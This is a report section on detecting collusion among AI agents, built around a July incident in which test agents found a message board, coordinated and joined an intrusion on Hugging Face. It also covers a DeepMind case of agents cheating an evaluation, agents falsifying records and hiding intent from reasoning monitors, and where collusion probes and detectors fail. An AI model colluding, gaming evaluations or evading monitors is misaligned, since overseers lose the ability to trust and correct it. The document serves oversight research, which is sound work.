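The share of agents looking for ways around their task might rise from 10 to 60 per cent after they find a message board. Over the same hours, the share among similar agents that never found the board might rise from 10 to 40 per cent, because they too were running out of ideas. The board would then account for only 20 points of the 50-point rise.

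The two groups have to be similar in model, task, budget and time already spent. Time spent would have been especially important in July, because agents usually found the board after getting stuck, and stuck agents behave differently from those making progress.

A before-and-after comparison can be informative even without an unexposed group, as in the case of the Hugging Face intrusion. Wijk and colleagues looked at 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began. About 20 per cent were taking part when one agent made a breakthrough early on 11 July, and over 90 per cent eventually joined, most of them within hours. Agents that first reached the board later that day also joined soon after they arrived. Because they arrived at different times, a single outside event does not explain their behaviour well.

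Influence is by far the most likely explanation, because hundreds of agents adopted something that one agent had just discovered and another had posted. But the rise from 20 to over 90 per cent doesn't prove it. Every agent in the comparison was on the board, and nearly all the transcripts came from a search for the board's location, so there were no unexposed agents to compare them with. Agents can also think of Hugging Face on their own. In May, an agent in a training run searched the site for a missing file because it guessed that its task came from there.

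OpenAI could estimate this background rate from the tens of thousands of other agents that ran the same test. It would need to count how many agents with equally hard tasks and similar budgets turned to Hugging Face without seeing the board.

Even with that comparison, the rise in participation wouldn't show whether agents joined because others had or because they judged the new discovery useful. It also doesn't measure how much they contributed, since some may have taken part only briefly.

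### Methods for finding coordinated accounts

Researchers who look for coordinated accounts on social media usually compare accounts with each other rather than judging each one alone. They link two accounts when both do the same unusual thing, such as sharing an obscure web page within seconds of each other, posting the same image or using a string of hashtags in the same order. They give rare matches more weight than common ones, then discard the weak links and look for clusters of accounts that remain closely connected.

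The method works because unconnected accounts seldom have rare things in common. If one account in a hundred shares a particular page, the chance that two unconnected accounts both share it is 1 in 10,000. Across 500 such pages, the two would have 0.05 matches on average, so five matches would be very suspicious.

Copies of a language model match much more often. In Anthropic's game-building project, 18 of 30 agents chose the same name for their branch of the code. Two of those 30 agents picked at random would match 35 per cent of the time, even without any contact. The expected number of matches therefore has to be estimated from copies of the same model working separately, rather than from people or a random choice among all possible names.

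The methods were also built for a different purpose, since social media companies usually want to know whether one operator secretly controls many accounts. Li, for example, concluded that one operator controlled the four Moltbook accounts that commented about 12 seconds apart. A company running its own agents already knows that they have one operator, so it can use a cluster as a list of agents whose first contacts are worth examining.

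### Collusion detectors

Several research teams have tried to detect collusion, in which some agents in a group secretly work towards a goal that the operator hasn't approved. Their detectors use either the agents' messages or their activations, which are the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. A probe is a small classifier trained on activations.

Researchers usually report a detector's accuracy as its AUROC, the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen guilty case a higher score than a randomly chosen innocent one. The AUROC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect detector.

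Rose and colleagues trained probes on simulated committee meetings in which some agents had secret instructions to collude, then tested them on other tasks. In one, blackjack players used innocent-looking table talk to signal which cards remained. The best probing method scored between 0.99 and 1.00 on each of four openly available models. Without examples, AI monitors that read only the conversation couldn't tell the colluding games from the honest ones. Even with examples from the probes' training data, Claude Sonnet caught only 11 of 20 colluding games.

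The probes transferred only partly to settings where agents colluded without being told to. In one of these settings, agents openly discussed their coordination in only 2 of 229 cases, so a monitor that relied on such discussion would have missed nearly all of them.

The near-perfect scores may also overstate how well the probes detect collusion. Mohsin and Rahman (2026), in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, point out that in the earlier tests every colluder had been instructed to collude and no honest agent had, so a probe could succeed by recognising the instruction. They added agents that received the same instruction but refused it, and agents that could choose freely. Their committees had three to eight members, who talked for four rounds and then voted.

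| What the probe had to separate | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Colluders from refusers, using the published method | 0.46 |
| The same, with a probe trained on refusers too | 1.00 |
| The same probe, with the instruction removed from the text | 0.61 |
| Agents that freely joined from those that refused, instruction removed | 0.73 |
| Honest agents from agents with the goal trained into them, no instruction | 0.995 |

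So the published probe couldn't distinguish agreeing to collude from being asked to. Another detector, which looks for agents whose internal state is unusual, flagged 88 per cent of the colluders and 85 per cent of the refusers. The result of 0.73 suggests that activations contain some trace of the decision itself. The last result is also encouraging, though the probe may have picked up some other trace of the training. At a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, the probe trained on free choices caught only 45 per cent of attempts, and the earlier calculation shows how many false alarms that rate produces when collusion is rare.

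The timing of a test can also inflate its results. A rule that only checked whether anyone had voted for the colluders' option scored 0.990 after the vote and detected nothing before it. Reading the public discussion before the vote didn't help much either, because in 57 per cent of attempts no colluder had argued openly for that option.

Probes like these need labelled examples, and nobody had any for the July message board. Molinari and Bettineschi (2026), in *Multi-Agent Collusion and the J-Space*, mention a second unanticipated case, from September 2026, in which 100 agents at Google DeepMind coordinated to cheat on an evaluation. Their own method needs no labels. It translates an agent's activations into words the model is inclined to say, then looks for concepts that two agents share with each other but not with the rest of the group. For agents i and j and a given concept, the score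 is

g_ij − (average g between i or j and each other agent)

where g measures how strongly both agents in a pair hold the concept, and any negative result counts as zero. If a shared task puts the same concept in every agent's activations, the two terms cancel. The method therefore removes one kind of common cause.

The detector scored 0.921 on average on the committee tasks, compared with 0.993 for probes trained on labelled examples. When agents had different jobs, it scored 0.519, barely better than guessing, because honest agents with related jobs also share concepts that the others lack. These tests also gave the method only one observation of each agent. A stable division of roles, one of the four signs above, would make this detector much less useful. Under its formula, a group in which everyone colluded equally would score zero.

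Most of these tests used a handful of agents with a hidden goal. The July group was far larger, and many of its members openly discussed working together, so a simpler detector was enough.

### Reading what agents write as they reason

Before posting its first message, PHASEONE10841 wrote in its reasoning that "other agents may solve same or related tasks" and that it could leave messages for them. Its board had no messages at that point. Other agents were just as explicit when they discovered the board. One wrote "We've found other agents!", and another wrote "We should obey collective" while considering whether to risk its own task.

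In a test where every agent is supposed to work alone, even a search for words like "peers" or "other agents" might have found these passages. It would have raised some false alarms, because an agent can wonder whether others exist without contacting them. But such wondering may be worth knowing about too, since the first message in OpenAI's timeline began with a guess that other agents might exist.

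Written reasoning can also help to show whether one agent influenced another or both acted alike for a shared reason. The agent that created the first successful mailbox wrote that it might introduce a new convention, which suggests it hadn't copied one. A later agent looked at another agent's mailbox and then wrote that it would use "this new convention". The two agents' actions were almost identical, and the difference is clear only from their reasoning and what they had read.

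Before the incident, OpenAI's monitoring of written reasoning focused on its staff's use of coding agents rather than on research tests like the one in July. The company searched the records of millions of earlier runs only after the incident, and found that agents had already used improvised channels in training.

OpenAI has since extended this monitoring to the training and testing of its frontier models. It says the current system would have caught the July agents in time. This is plausible given how open they were, but OpenAI improved its searches with hindsight, so the July case isn't an independent test. The company also gives no false-alarm rate.

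People can't read millions of transcripts, so they rely on other AI models, which gave Wijk and colleagues mixed results. One search, for agents that considered alerting a human, flagged ten passages, of which only three to six were real examples. Another, for falsified records, missed a case involving PHASEONE10841, probably the best-studied agent. An AI analyst also reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The share of agents showing a clear interest in altering their transcripts depended on the definition, ranging from at least 20 per cent under a narrow one to about half under looser ones.

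Such errors are much less serious when the models only choose passages for people to read than when an investigator uses the labels to compare exposed and unexposed agents. The comparison is especially vulnerable if the labelling model can see that an agent was on the board and is more likely to call its behaviour coordinated for that reason. Hiding that information from the model would help.

The July agents also wrote freely in their reasoning, perhaps because they didn't expect it to count against them. One doubted whether its thoughts were logged. OpenAI tries to avoid training models on their written reasoning, and Wijk and colleagues suggest this may be why the agents were much more careful about their recorded actions than about their reasoning.

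Training a model on its written reasoning can make that reasoning less informative. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues penalised a model when its reasoning revealed an intention to cheat on programming tasks. The model learned to hide the intention and still cheated often. They studied only a single model, but a penalty for mentioning other agents could plausibly have the same effect.

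A company can reduce this risk by keeping alerts from written reasoning out of the training reward and using them to pause and investigate runs. It can also check the reasoning against logs of what each agent wrote and read, which record contact between agents whether or not they mention it.
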